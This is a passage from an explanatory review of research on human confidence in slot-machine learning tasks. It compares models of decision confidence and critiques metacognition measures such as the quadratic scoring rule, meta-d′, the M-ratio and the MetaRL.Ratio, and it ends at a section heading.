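They therefore tried a hybrid model, in which decision confidence is a weighted combination of P(correct) and overall value confidence. Late in a block, a player knows both machines well, so overall value confidence keeps decision confidence up even when the choice is wrong. With the hybrid, the correlations rose to 0.93 for right choices and 0.90 for wrong ones. It fit 65 of the 89 people better than P(correct) alone. Its fit was clearly better in the two new experiments and about the same in Boldt and colleagues' data.

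Overall value confidence is a strange thing to add, because it doesn't reflect how hard the choice was. People who relied on it heavily would sometimes be more confident in a hopeless guess than in an easy choice. But for most people, it only slightly distorts a mostly sensible judgement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight on P(correct) averaged 0.95, though it ranged from 0.26 to 0.99.

Comay and colleagues acknowledge that not every rational model predicts the folded-X pattern, so its absence does not prove that people reason badly. Their case depends on how well one formula fits, and that formula assumes that players remember every payoff in the block. A player who forgets some payoffs would have different estimates, so choices that are obvious mistakes under the model might seem reasonable to the player.

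### Does confidence follow the chosen machine alone?

Desender and Verguts concluded instead that decision confidence in their data reflects the estimated value of the chosen machine, whatever the other one is worth. A player who judged confidence this way would be too confident when both machines pay well and too doubtful when both pay badly. Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2023) use a similar idea to explain why people are more confident when they play for gains than when they try to avoid losses, as in the experiments of Lebreton and colleagues.

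Comay and colleagues tested a version of this account that combines the value of the chosen machine with the gap between the two estimates and ignores uncertainty. In the three main datasets, the hybrid model fit only slightly better, by too little to show which model is right. The count of 65 out of 89 people comes from a comparison that did not include this version. On wrong choices, it predicted more confidence than people reported, while P(correct) predicted less.

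To distinguish between the two accounts, Comay and colleagues ran another experiment with 15 people. The better machine always paid 30 points more than the other on average, but its average varied between 40 and 60 from block to block, and each machine's payoffs could be either steady or erratic. The rival model fitted the data poorly. Letting it rescale the values improved the fit, but the hybrid still fitted clearly better. This is good evidence that uncertainty matters, though the group was small.

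Boldt and colleagues' first experiment is also evidence against the idea that people ignore the machine they didn't choose. Players reported less confidence when they had rated that machine higher. The chosen machine's value had a stronger effect, so people may well give it too much weight without completely ignoring the other machine.

The reversal task can hardly distinguish these possibilities, because a player who thinks the left machine is worth 60 already knows that the right one is worth 40. Basing confidence only on the chosen machine's value would be sensible in this task, but it would mislead the player if the two machines' values changed independently.

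### What the reviewers doubted

The journal *eLife* published *Confidence phenotypes* with three reviews, and its authors have not yet revised the paper in response. The editors call the study valuable and the evidence solid. The reviewers mostly accept the account of value confidence but are more doubtful about the hybrid model.

Two reviewers object that the study never directly tests how value confidence and decision confidence interact. In the experiments on decision confidence, players did not report their overall value confidence; the model computed it from the payoffs. One reviewer suggests measuring both kinds of confidence in the same people. Boldt and colleagues did this and found that the two were correlated. The hybrid model implies that people add value confidence a second time, but a correlation between the ratings is not enough to show this, because P(correct) already depends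 on how precise the value estimates are. Testing it would require computing P(correct) from each player's own ratings and checking whether value confidence still explains anything more.

The third reviewer is concerned that the hybrid may fit better simply because people become more confident with practice, since P(correct) and overall value confidence both tend to change as a block goes on. Comay and colleagues checked that their method can tell the hybrid from the pure formula, and on simulated players it almost always could. But none of the simulated players had confidence that just drifted upwards, so this check does not answer the objection.

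Another dispute concerns the "phenotypes" of the title. People who gave more weight to P(correct) in their confidence ratings made better choices, and their ratings distinguished right choices from wrong ones more accurately. One reviewer points out that the weights vary continuously and do not fall into types. Another reviewer calls the analysis circular because the weights and the outcomes come from the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for the result about metacognition, because P(correct) is usually higher on right choices than on wrong ones, so ratings that follow it closely will distinguish the two almost by definition.

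This criticism applies less to a result from Boldt and colleagues' second experiment. Players whose value confidence fell more when payoffs had been erratic also had higher metacognitive efficiency in their choices. The fall in confidence was measured on trials where players rated the machines, and metacognitive efficiency on trials where they chose. The correlation was modest (0.37 in size), and the group had only 30 people.

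### What remains untested when payoffs change

Boldt et al. and Comay et al. kept each machine's payoffs stable within a block, so their models did not need to account for old payoffs becoming misleading. In such a task, a learner should grow more certain throughout each block, apart from occasional surprises. The experiments can't show how far value confidence falls after the payoffs swap, how quickly it recovers, or whether people are still overconfident in their wrong choices when most of those choices follow a change.

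The reversal task would help with the reviewer's worry about time, because confidence should fall and recover about nineteen times in a session while practice only accumulates. It is less suited to separating the two ingredients of the hybrid model. A player who has learned the two average payouts is unsure what the left machine pays only to the extent that they are unsure whether it is the better one. The two ingredients would therefore differ only if the player knowingly picked the worse machine, and someone who understands the swaps has little reason to do that.

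Machines that drift independently would give a better test. A player who stays with one machine for thirty trials becomes less sure of the other's value while remaining fairly certain that the current one is better. The hybrid model implies that decision confidence would fall more than P(correct) in this case. The published experiments on decision confidence discussed here do not include this comparison.

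### Confidence leak

Part of a person's confidence report may carry over from their report on the previous trial, regardless of the choice they are now judging. This is called confidence leak. Suppose a player reports 90 per cent confidence, then gets a bad payoff and feels only 50 per cent confident in their next choice. If their new report gives one-fifth of the weight to the previous report and four-fifths to their current judgement, they will report 58 per cent.

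Ershadmanesh and colleagues measured the correlation between each confidence rating and the one before it, called the lag-one autocorrelation. It averaged 0.51 in the easier condition, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

This figure reflects more than the leak. An ideal observer's confidence also resembles its previous value, because each belief is the starting point for the next. In the example of four bad payoffs in the harder condition, belief fell from 0.95 to 0.35 in steps, without any leak. Isolating the leak requires removing the resemblance that the player's changing beliefs explain. When Ershadmanesh and colleagues added a carry-over term to a learning model fitted to the ratings, the fit improved slightly, which suggests that some of the resemblance is leak. But the term could also have improved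 the fit because the model describes people's beliefs too crudely.

Leak distorts confidence ratings most around a swap. Ratings stay too high on the first wrong choices because confidence carries over from the good stretch before. They then stay too low on the first right choices after the player changes machines. Both errors make the ratings worse at separating right choices from wrong ones, even if the player privately judges each choice accurately.

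Leak might also explain part of what Comay and colleagues found. Late in a stable block, wrong choices are rare and usually follow confident right choices. Carry-over from those trials would raise confidence in the wrong choices. The hybrid model explains this same departure from P(correct) by overall value confidence. None of the decision confidence models they compared includes carry-over, so we can't tell from their results how much each explanation contributes.

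### Confident people pay less attention to feedback

Confidence also affects how people use feedback. Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, report three experiments with 25 people each. Players had to learn which of two mouse buttons went with which of two pictures, with new pictures every 16 trials. After each response, they saw a smiling or displeased face, which they knew was accurate only 75 per cent of the time. They earned money for correct responses rather than for smiles.

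In a study by Ben Yehuda and colleagues, people's accuracy levelled off about four trials before their confidence did, so for a period their confidence kept rising while their performance hardly changed. A displeased face after a correct response lowered confidence less in the second half of this period, when people were more confident, than in the first.

A model that learns from prediction errors, like the simple one used for slot machines, gets this backwards. The higher the probability it assigns to a smile, the larger the error when none comes, and the more it changes its estimate. Bayes' rule gets the direction right. If feedback is 75 per cent reliable, a displeased face divides the odds by 3, so someone who was 75 per cent sure drops to 50 per cent, while someone who was 95 per cent sure drops only to 86 per cent.

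People discounted feedback even more than they should under Bayes' rule. Ben Yehuda and colleagues best matched the average learning and confidence curves by assuming that people treated feedback as 60 per cent reliable. On that assumption, a displeased face divides the odds by only 1.5, so someone who is 95 per cent sure drops to 93 per cent. People also discounted feedback more as a block went on, although its true reliability never changed.

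In the second experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They focused on the P300, a peak in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after an event. The P300 is associated with attention to feedback, and it was smaller when the player had reported high confidence on the previous trial, even after allowing for how far the block had progressed. Confidence had no clear effect on another signal, which reflects whether feedback is good or bad.

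In half of the blocks of the third experiment, players could choose whether to spend two points to see the feedback face. A correct response earned three points. How early players stopped choosing feedback depended on when their confidence levelled off, and hardly at all on when their accuracy did. Once they had declined feedback twice in a row, they chose it on only 3 per cent of the remaining trials. None of these experiments manipulated confidence, so something that changes along with it could be responsible, although three different measures gave consistent results.

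Ignoring feedback did fairly little harm in this task because the right answer stayed the same throughout a block. In a reversal task, the first signs of a swap arrive after a long run of good payoffs, when a confident player is least inclined to take them seriously. Consider a player who gives every payoff half its proper weight in the formula for the odds, as if 40 points were 45. This underweighting is milder than what Ben Yehuda and colleagues inferred. If the worse machine always paid exactly 40, the player would change machines after two bad payoffs instead of one in the easier condition, and after six instead of four in the harder one. Over nineteen swaps, the player would make 19 extra mistakes in the easier condition and 38 in the harder one.

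The Leuven students don't seem to have been this complacent. When Ershadmanesh and colleagues fitted the simple learning model to their choices, the learning rate averaged 0.94 in the easier condition and 0.89 in the harder one, which means that the students' estimates depended almost entirely on the latest payoff. They had been told that swaps were coming, so they had a reason to keep watching.

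## Scoring confidence against choices

The simplest way to score confidence reports is to measure how far each one was from the truth. The quadratic scoring rule (QSR) uses the average squared gap:

QSR = 1 − (1/N) Σ (confidence − correct)²

N is the number of trials, and "correct" is 1 if the player picked the better machine and 0 otherwise. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so Ershadmanesh and colleagues convert their 1-to-5 ratings by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. Forecasters call the average squared gap between confidence and "correct" the Brier score. The QSR is one minus the Brier score, so a perfect QSR is 1.

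Here are five trials from a player whose machines swap just before trial 2.

| Trial | Choice | Confidence | Squared gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 5 | right | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The scores add up to 3.73, so the QSR is 3.73 / 5 = 0.746. Most of the loss comes from trial 2, when the player had seen no sign of the swap. Someone who reported 0.5 every time would have scored 0.75 on each trial, whatever happened, and done slightly better.

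### Why honest reports earn the most

Suppose a player's choice has probability p of being right and the player reports q. The squared gap is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise. On average, this gives

expected score = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

After choosing, the player controls only q, and the last term is smallest when q equals p. A player who is right with probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.79 from reporting 0.7, compared with 0.70 from reporting 1 and 0.75 from reporting 0.5. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

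Squaring the gap is essential because it removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the rule subtracted the gap itself, the same player would expect to score 0.58 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

This guarantee applies only if the reports are probabilities. With two machines, the lowest answer in the Leuven task, "this was a guess", means a 50 per cent chance of being right, but the conversion turns it into 0, which means the choice was certainly wrong. A student who is guessing and says so therefore has an expected score of 0.5, but would have an expected score of 0.75 after marking the middle of the scale.

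The conversion also affects whether the students look underconfident or slightly overconfident. Their average rating in the easier condition was 3.98, which converts to 0.75, well below their accuracy of 86 per cent. If the scale really runs from 50 to 100 per cent, the same average means 87 per cent, almost equal to their accuracy. In the harder condition, their accuracy was 78 per cent, and their average rating of 3.79 converts to 0.70, or to 85 per cent if the scale starts at 50.

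### High scores without insight

The QSR's main fault comes from the term p(1 − p), which shrinks as a player gets better at the task. Suppose Carla is right on 86 per cent of trials and always reports 0.86. Her score is 1 − 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.88. Dan is right on 60 per cent of trials, and reports 0.7 when he is right and 0.5 when he is wrong. His average squared gap is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154, so he scores 0.85. Carla scores higher even though only Dan's reports show which choices were wrong.

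A standard way of splitting the Brier score, which Fleming and Lau describe, shows where the points come from:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it depends only on the choices. For the other two terms, we group trials by confidence report and find the share of correct choices in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's report and its share of correct choices. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share and the player's overall accuracy. Both averages weight each group by its number of trials.

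The table also includes Anna and Ben from the first section, who are both right on 60 per cent of trials. Anna reports confidence of 0.9 when she is right and 0.8 when she is wrong, while Ben always reports 0.6.

| Player | Outcome variance | Calibration error | Resolution | QSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Dan | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
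| Anna | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

Carla owes her whole lead to making few mistakes. Ben beats Anna because her overconfidence costs slightly more than her perfect resolution earns. (Fleming and Lau suggest that Anna could raise her resolution by spacing her ratings more widely. By their own formula she can't, because resolution can never exceed outcome variance and hers already equals it.)

Calibration error is also used on its own. Machine learning researchers usually average the absolute gaps rather than the squared ones and call the result expected calibration error. It shows whether choices made with 80 per cent confidence are correct about 80 per cent of the time, but not whether the player can tell a good choice from a bad one, since Ben and Carla both have zero calibration error.

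### Two ways of rescaling the reports

People also score better on the QSR if they use the upper part of the scale when their accuracy is high. Among the students in Ershadmanesh and colleagues' study, the QSR's correlation with average confidence was 0.77 in the easier condition. We would expect this if most converted ratings were too low for the students' accuracy, because rating everything higher would then have brought a student closer to the truth on average.

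Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, showed the same effect by simulation. They took real confidence ratings from people who were right about 75 per cent of the time and artificially raised them. The QSR went up, although the change added no information about which answers were right.

To reduce this dependence, Ershadmanesh and colleagues rescale each student's reports with a straight line, chosen to give that student the highest possible QSR. This lowers the correlation with average confidence from 0.77 to 0.31. If the fit can use any straight line, the result has a simple form:

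best QSR = 1 − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − r²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness over trials, which researchers call phi. Adding the same amount to every confidence report no longer changes the score, but the score still depends on accuracy. A player who is right 86 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.3 scores 0.89, while one who is right 60 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.6 scores 0.85.

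The remaining 0.31 may partly reflect better players being justifiably more confident, and it may also reflect a limit on the fit. When Ershadmanesh and colleagues rescale the confidence of their learning models, they keep the new scale within the range of the old one. If they do the same here, the fit can shift a student's reports or move them closer together, but it can't move them further apart. Anna's score would then rise only from 0.74 to 0.79, whereas an unrestricted line would turn her 0.8 into 0 and her 0.9 into 1, giving her a perfect score.

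A cruder method stretches each player's reports so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

stretched report = (report − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Coda-Forno and colleagues score language models this way and cite Carpenter and colleagues for the method. But Carpenter and colleagues assign 0 and 1 to the ends of the rating scale, even if a person never uses those ratings.

Unlike the fitted line, stretching ignores whether the choices were right, so it can turn noise into extreme confidence reports. Suppose someone is right 60 per cent of the time and their reports vary at random between 0.58 and 0.62. Their plain QSR is about 0.76. Stretching spreads the reports evenly from 0 to 1, and the score falls to 0.67. The fitted line would flatten the random variation and leave the score at about 0.76. Stretching can't produce a score for Ben and Carla because their reports are constant,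 so the highest equals the lowest and the formula divides by zero.

Stretching also penalises honest reports. A player who has a 60 per cent chance of being right on half of the trials and a 90 per cent chance on the rest, and who reports exactly these figures, gets a plain QSR of 0.835. Stretching changes every 0.6 to 0 (certainly wrong) and every 0.9 to 1 (certainly right), which lowers the score to 0.65.

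A single unusual report can also change the result. Stretching gives Anna a perfect score over 100 trials. If she reports 0.1 instead of 0.8 on one of her 40 mistakes, her reports on the other 39 stretch to 0.875 instead of 0. Her score then falls to 0.70, even though the changed report was closer to the truth.

### The area under the type-2 ROC curve

Another approach uses only the order of the reports, not their numerical values. The experimenter picks a cut-off, treats every report above it as "confident", and finds the share of right choices and the share of wrong choices that were confident. Repeating this for every cut-off and plotting one share against the other gives the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, where "type-2" means that the curve is about judgements of one's own choices. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly picked right choice received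 a higher report than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half.

In the five trials above, the right choices had reports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the wrong ones had 0.9 and 0.5. Pairing each right choice with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right choice has the higher report in three of them, and one is a tie, which counts as half, so the area is 3.5 / 6 = 0.58. An area of 0.5 means no insight and 1 means perfect separation. Anna and Dan both get 1, and Ben and Carla get 0.5.

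Shifting or stretching the reports doesn't change their order, so in theory the area is free of bias. In practice, someone who uses only the top two points of a four-point scale loses distinctions they might otherwise have expressed.

The area also depends on how well people do the task. To work out how much, we need a model of where confidence comes from.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Signal detection theory, the usual model for perception experiments, assumes that each trial gives the person a single noisy piece of evidence. In a two-machine task, positive evidence would favour the left machine and negative evidence the right one. The evidence follows one bell curve when left is better and another when right is better. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

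d′ = z(share of left choices when left is better) − z(share of left choices when right is better)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations. If a player is right 86 per cent of the time whichever machine is better, the shares are 0.86 and 0.14, and d′ is 1.08 + 1.08 = 2.16.

An ideal observer in this model bases its confidence on the same evidence as its choice and is more confident the further the evidence lies from zero. Its d′ therefore determines its type-2 ROC curve. The table gives the area under this curve for an ideal observer with no preference for either side.

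| Accuracy | d′ | Area under the type-2 ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 78% | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 86% | 2.2 | 0.82 |

All three observers make the best possible use of their evidence, so their areas differ only because the quality of their evidence differs. An area of 0.74 is the highest possible for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time, but someone who is right 86 per cent of the time could score higher.

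Meta-d′ corrects for this by estimating the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence reports. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, the most widely used measure of metacognitive efficiency. If a player is right 86 per cent of the time and has an area of 0.74, meta-d′ is about 1.5 and the M-ratio about 0.7. The usual method fits the whole pattern of ratings rather than the area alone. Fleming and Lau interpret such a value as meaning that 30 per cent of the evidence behind the choice was unavailable to the confidence judgement. Rahnev warns against assuming this automatically, because other factors can move the ratio away from 1.

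Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give an example of why the correction matters. They had three language models classify sentences in three tasks and rate their confidence in each answer. Across the combinations of model and task, the area had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. In one comparison, the area and the M-ratio ranked two models' insight in opposite orders. Mistral-Medium had a higher M-ratio when classifying sentences as spoken or written than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had when classifying them as positive or negative, but its area was smaller, in line with its lower d′.

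### What goes wrong when difficulty varies

The M-ratio assumes that all trials are equally difficult. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. Half of the trials show an invisible image, so people are right 50 per cent of the time, and the other half show one that nobody could miss, which makes overall accuracy 75 per cent. Anyone can report low confidence for the invisible images and high confidence for the obvious ones.

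In 100 trials, this person makes 75 right choices, 50 with high confidence and 25 with low, and 25 wrong choices, all with low confidence. The area is 0.83, compared with 0.71 for an ideal observer who is right 75 per cent of the time on trials that are all equally difficult. The M-ratio would therefore be well above 1, even though the person can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one and has no mistakes to detect on the easy trials.

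Rahnev and Fleming then measured the effect in real data. In an earlier experiment, 31 people had judged which of two displays contained an image of higher contrast, while a computer kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy near 71 per cent. Rahnev and Fleming calculated five measures for each person, once from the trials at that person's most common contrast and once from all 500 trials. Using all the trials raised all five measures, including the area by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.178, while d′ did not change reliably. The increase remained when they analyzed random samples of equal size, so it was not due to the larger number of trials. It was larger for people whose contrast had varied more.

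*Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that the increase is not guaranteed to be the same for everyone, so it may not cancel out in comparisons between groups. For example, if patients' concentration fluctuates more than healthy people's, the contrast might be adjusted by larger amounts for them, which would inflate their scores more.

Difficulty varies much more in a reversal bandit. Suppose that in each stretch of 20 trials a player is right on 40 per cent of the first four and 97.5 per cent of the other 16, for 86 per cent overall. If the player reports low confidence on the first four trials and high confidence on the rest, the area is 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the ideal observer with the same accuracy.

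Recognising a confusing period is arguably an insight the task should measure, because after a swap the player has to notice from the payoffs that something has changed. In a perception experiment, by contrast, the experimenter makes the image faint. It is therefore reasonable to count reports that reflect this insight as sensitivity. The M-ratio is still unsuitable, because signal detection theory's model of an ideal observer doesn't account for swaps or earlier payoffs. Its d′ is the wrong standard for this task, and a ratio of 1 no longer means that the player has used all the available evidence.

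Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty or, failing that, calculating the measure separately for each level and averaging the results. Neither works well here, because a session with 19 swaps has only 19 trials at each position after a swap, and Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials for any estimate. Accuracy can also fall to 50 per cent or below on the first trials after a swap. This makes d′ zero or negative, and dividing by it gives a meaningless ratio.

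### How the measures compare

Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognitive ability on six large data sets from perception experiments. To check that the measures respond to insight, he corrupted a few ratings in two of the data sets, lowering confidence by one point on some right answers and raising it by the same amount on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should.

He then looked at what else affects the measures. The table shows how much five of them changed when the task was easier and when he recoded the ratings to be higher overall. The changes are in Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations, and an ideal measure would have 0 in both columns. Meta-noise comes from a model in which extra noise affects the confidence rating but not the choice, and a higher value means worse insight.

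| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the type-2 ROC curve | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which removes most of the effect of performance. Subtracting d′ instead removes less of it, leaving an effect of −0.58. Rahnev concludes that no measure is clearly better than the M-ratio and recommends it as the default, together with at least one other measure.

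The M-ratio has low reliability from one day to another, which is a weakness when comparing individuals. In one data set that followed 70 people over six days, its reliability was only 0.42 (1 would mean perfect consistency), even with 400 trials per estimate. The simple difference between a person's average confidence on right and wrong choices reached 0.75. Part of that advantage may come from accuracy, which was fairly stable and strongly affects the simple difference.

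These results apply only partly to changing bandits. The QSR was not among the 17 measures, and none of the data came from a learning task. When an experiment has several levels of difficulty, Rahnev recommends fitting meta-noise or a similar model to all of them together, but this requires knowing which trials belong to which level. In a bandit, a trial's difficulty depends on what the player has learned so far. For this reason, Ershadmanesh and colleagues based their own measure of efficiency, the MetaRL.Ratio, on a model of learning instead of signal detection theory.

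## Separating insight from skill at choosing

Ershadmanesh and colleagues apply the idea behind meta-d′ to learning. They find the simulated learner whose confidence best matches a student's reports, then have it play the slot machines. If it plays about as well as a learner modelled on the student's choices, the student's confidence was as good as their choices.

The MetaRL.Ratio therefore requires two versions of the simple learning model for each student, each with its own learning rate α and inverse temperature β. The Forward model uses the values of α and β that best match the student's choices, and the Backward model uses the values that best match the student's confidence reports.

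### Fitting the two models

For any α and β, the learning model can go through a student's session trial by trial, update its estimates from the payoffs the student received, and give a probability for each choice. To fit the Forward model, the experimenter searches for the α and β that make the student's actual choices most probable, which means maximising

Σ log P(choice made)

over all trials. The Backward model goes through the same choices and payoffs, but its probability for the chosen machine now stands for confidence. People use rating scales differently, so a straight line converts the probability into a rating:

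model confidence = L + (H − L) × P(choice made)

L and H are the ratings that correspond to probabilities of 0 and 1. The experimenter picks α, β, L and H together, to minimise

Σ (model confidence − reported confidence)²

In the easier condition, L averaged 2.15 and H averaged 4.51 on the scale from 1 to 5, so a choice with a probability of one half corresponded to a rating of about 3.3. The fit estimates these bounds, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether "this was a guess" means 0 or 50 per cent, as they must with the QSR.

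Reports can favour one learning rate over another. For example, a student has estimates of 60 for the left machine and 40 for the right. The machines then swap, and the student plays left three times, getting 40 points each time. The table compares the student's ratings with those of two candidate models, both with β = 0.15, L = 2 and H = 4.5.

| Trial after the swap | Student's rating | Model with α = 0.9 | Model with α = 0.3 |
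|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The slower learner matches these ratings much better. If the same student usually changed machines after a single bad payoff, the Forward model would have a high learning rate and the Backward model a low one. The real students showed this pattern on average. In the easier condition, their learning rates were 0.94 in the Forward model and 0.66 in the Backward model, so their confidence changed more slowly than their choices.

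Anyone who repeats the fitting should check the units of the payoffs. The Forward model's β averaged 15, and if payoffs were in points, this would make choosing an option valued 10 points lower practically impossible. Ershadmanesh and colleagues almost certainly rescaled the payoffs first. If they divided them by 100, a β of 15 would equal 0.15 per point, the value in the example. They also repeated each fit 120 times, because a single search can settle on values that aren't the best.

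### Letting the models play

Once it has its parameters, each model plays the task by itself, making its own choices and learning from its own payoffs. Ershadmanesh and colleagues ran every model 100 times and recorded how often it picked the better machine. They then calculated

MetaRL.Ratio = performance of the Backward model / performance of the Forward model

| | Easier condition | Harder condition |
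|---|---|---|
| Students' own performance | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Forward model | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Backward model | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| MetaRL.Ratio | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The last row averages the students' individual ratios, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the averages above it. A ratio below 1 means that a student's reports suggest less skill than the student's choices do. A ratio above 1 is possible if the reports reflect information that the choices didn't, for example when a student notices that they pressed the wrong key.

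The Backward model plays badly partly because its learning rule is crude. The Forward model has the same rule, so dividing by its performance should remove most of this handicap. Dividing by the student's own performance, which would give 0.71 / 0.86 = 0.83 in the easier condition, would wrongly count the handicap as poor insight.

### Checks on simulated and real players

Ershadmanesh and colleagues first tested the ratio on simulated players whose confidence came from the same estimates as their choices. These players should score 1 because their confidence draws on neither more nor less information than their choices do. The ratio stayed at 1, with a standard deviation below 0.01, as the researchers varied the learning rate from 0.05 to 1 and the inverse temperature from 5 to 90.

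They also paired the students' real choices with artificial reports that gave the highest rating to every right choice and the lowest to every wrong one. Adding random noise to these ratings lowered the Backward model's performance but did not affect the Forward model's, because the choices had not changed. In their earlier conference paper, Ershadmanesh and colleagues had found that the Backward model performed better than the Forward model when the reports were perfect in this way, and worse when they were random.

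These checks show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The players in the first check learned by the same rule that the researchers then fitted to them. The psychologists' guide *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes recovering known parameters from simulated data as a best case, because real behaviour is probably more complex than any model of it.

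A player who reasoned like the ideal observer would be a harder test. The player's choices and confidence would come from the same belief, so the right score would be 1. But the simple learning rule describes that belief badly. The values of α and β that best fit the choices might not match those that best fit the reports, and the ratio could then differ from 1 even though the player's insight was perfect. Lapses of attention raise a similar difficulty. Rahnev and Fleming argue that changes in alertness during a session can inflate measures of metacognition just as changes in an image can, and a model with one α and one β for the whole session does not allow for changes in alertness.

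Among the real students, the ratio had almost no correlation with performance (−0.07). With 54 students, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.33 and 0.20, so the result rules out a strong dependence on skill but not a modest one. The ratio was also unrelated to the Forward model's learning rate and inverse temperature.

The other main evidence comes from comparing the two conditions. The students and both models did worse when payoffs became more erratic, but the ratio did not change significantly. It was slightly lower when payoffs were less erratic, at 0.93 against 0.95. Rahnev found the same pattern when dividing five measures of sensitivity by the values expected from performance. All five ratios were slightly lower on easier tasks in each of three data sets.

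All of this evidence comes from one group of students and one kind of task. Ershadmanesh and colleagues say they plan to test the ratio in games about avoiding losses and in tasks without reversals.

### A floor that moves with skill

A Backward model that chose at random would still pick the better machine half the time. With the Forward model at 0.76, a student whose reports were worthless would therefore get a ratio of 0.50 / 0.76, or about 0.66, rather than 0. Nearly all of the usable range lies between 0.66 and 1, so the average of 0.93 looks less impressive than it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

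The floor also depends on how well the Forward model performs. The last column of the table is for a Backward model that performs half as far above chance as the Forward model.

| Forward model's performance | Ratio with a random Backward model | Ratio when half the lead remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

A ratio of 0.83 could thus come from a poor player with no insight or an average player with a fair amount. Because poor players can't get a low ratio, the ratio depends on skill, especially among people with little insight. The students may have had too much insight for this dependence to show.

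The M-ratio does not have this problem, because meta-d′ is 0 when confidence carries no information. Another ratio that Rahnev tested does, because it divides the area under the type-2 ROC curve, which is 0.5 without insight, by the area expected from performance. Of his five ratios, this one depended most on how easy the task was, with an effect of −0.39, about twice the M-ratio's.

An obvious repair is to subtract chance from both performances before dividing:

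(Backward performance − 0.5) / (Forward performance − 0.5)

With the average performances in the study, this gives 0.21 / 0.26 = 0.81 in the easier condition and 0.14 / 0.18 = 0.78 in the harder one. Efficiency still seems to barely change with difficulty, although a proper test would need each student's figures. However, the corrected ratio is unstable when a person's Forward model is barely better than chance. If the model is right 52 per cent of the time, the denominator is 0.02, and a tiny error in either performance would change the result greatly.

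The measure in the 2023 conference paper had a much higher floor, because it compared the points the models earned instead of how often they were right. A model that picks the better machine 79 per cent of the time averages 55.8 points per trial and one that picks at random averages 50, so the ratio of random to skilled earnings is 0.90. On that measure, 56 of the 60 students scored below 1.

Neither ratio is meaningful for someone who gives the same rating on every trial. If L and H are almost equal, the Backward model reproduces constant ratings perfectly with any learning rate and inverse temperature. Its performance then depends on where the search happens to stop.

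### Average confidence, the QSR and the number of trials

The bounds L and H are meant to keep a student's general level of confidence from affecting the ratio. They reduce the ratio's correlation with average confidence from 0.85 to 0.40. Some of the remaining correlation could be real, since people with better insight may also have better reasons to be confident, but Ershadmanesh and colleagues treat it as a fault to reduce. If two groups differ in average confidence, a difference in their ratios may partly reflect that.

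The evidence that the Backward model's performance measures sensitivity is also uneven. In the easier condition, its performance correlated at 0.50 with the QSR and 0.39 with the rescaled QSR, but neither correlation was significant in the harder condition. In the results given in the article's supplement, the Backward model's performance was related to average confidence in the easier condition but not in the harder one. The QSR depends heavily on average confidence, so the two measures may have agreed partly because both were higher for more confident students. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since the rescaled QSR is only weakly related to average confidence and still correlated with the Backward model's performance.

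The QSR has faults too, so a disagreement with it doesn't show which measure is wrong. Still, agreement with the QSR was the main test of the Backward model's performance on real reports, and they agreed in only one of the two conditions.

The ratio also needs long sessions. Ershadmanesh and colleagues calculated it from the first part of each session and compared the result with the ratio from all 400 trials. The two were closer after about 100 trials, and the gap between them varied much less from student to student after about 280. Even 280 trials may be too few. The early trials are part of the full session, so the two estimates must converge as trial 400 approaches, whether or not the final value is accurate. A better test would give the same people a second session of the same difficulty. Rahnev did this for the M-ratio and found poor reliability from day to day, even with 400 trials.

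### Why the Forward model plays worse than people

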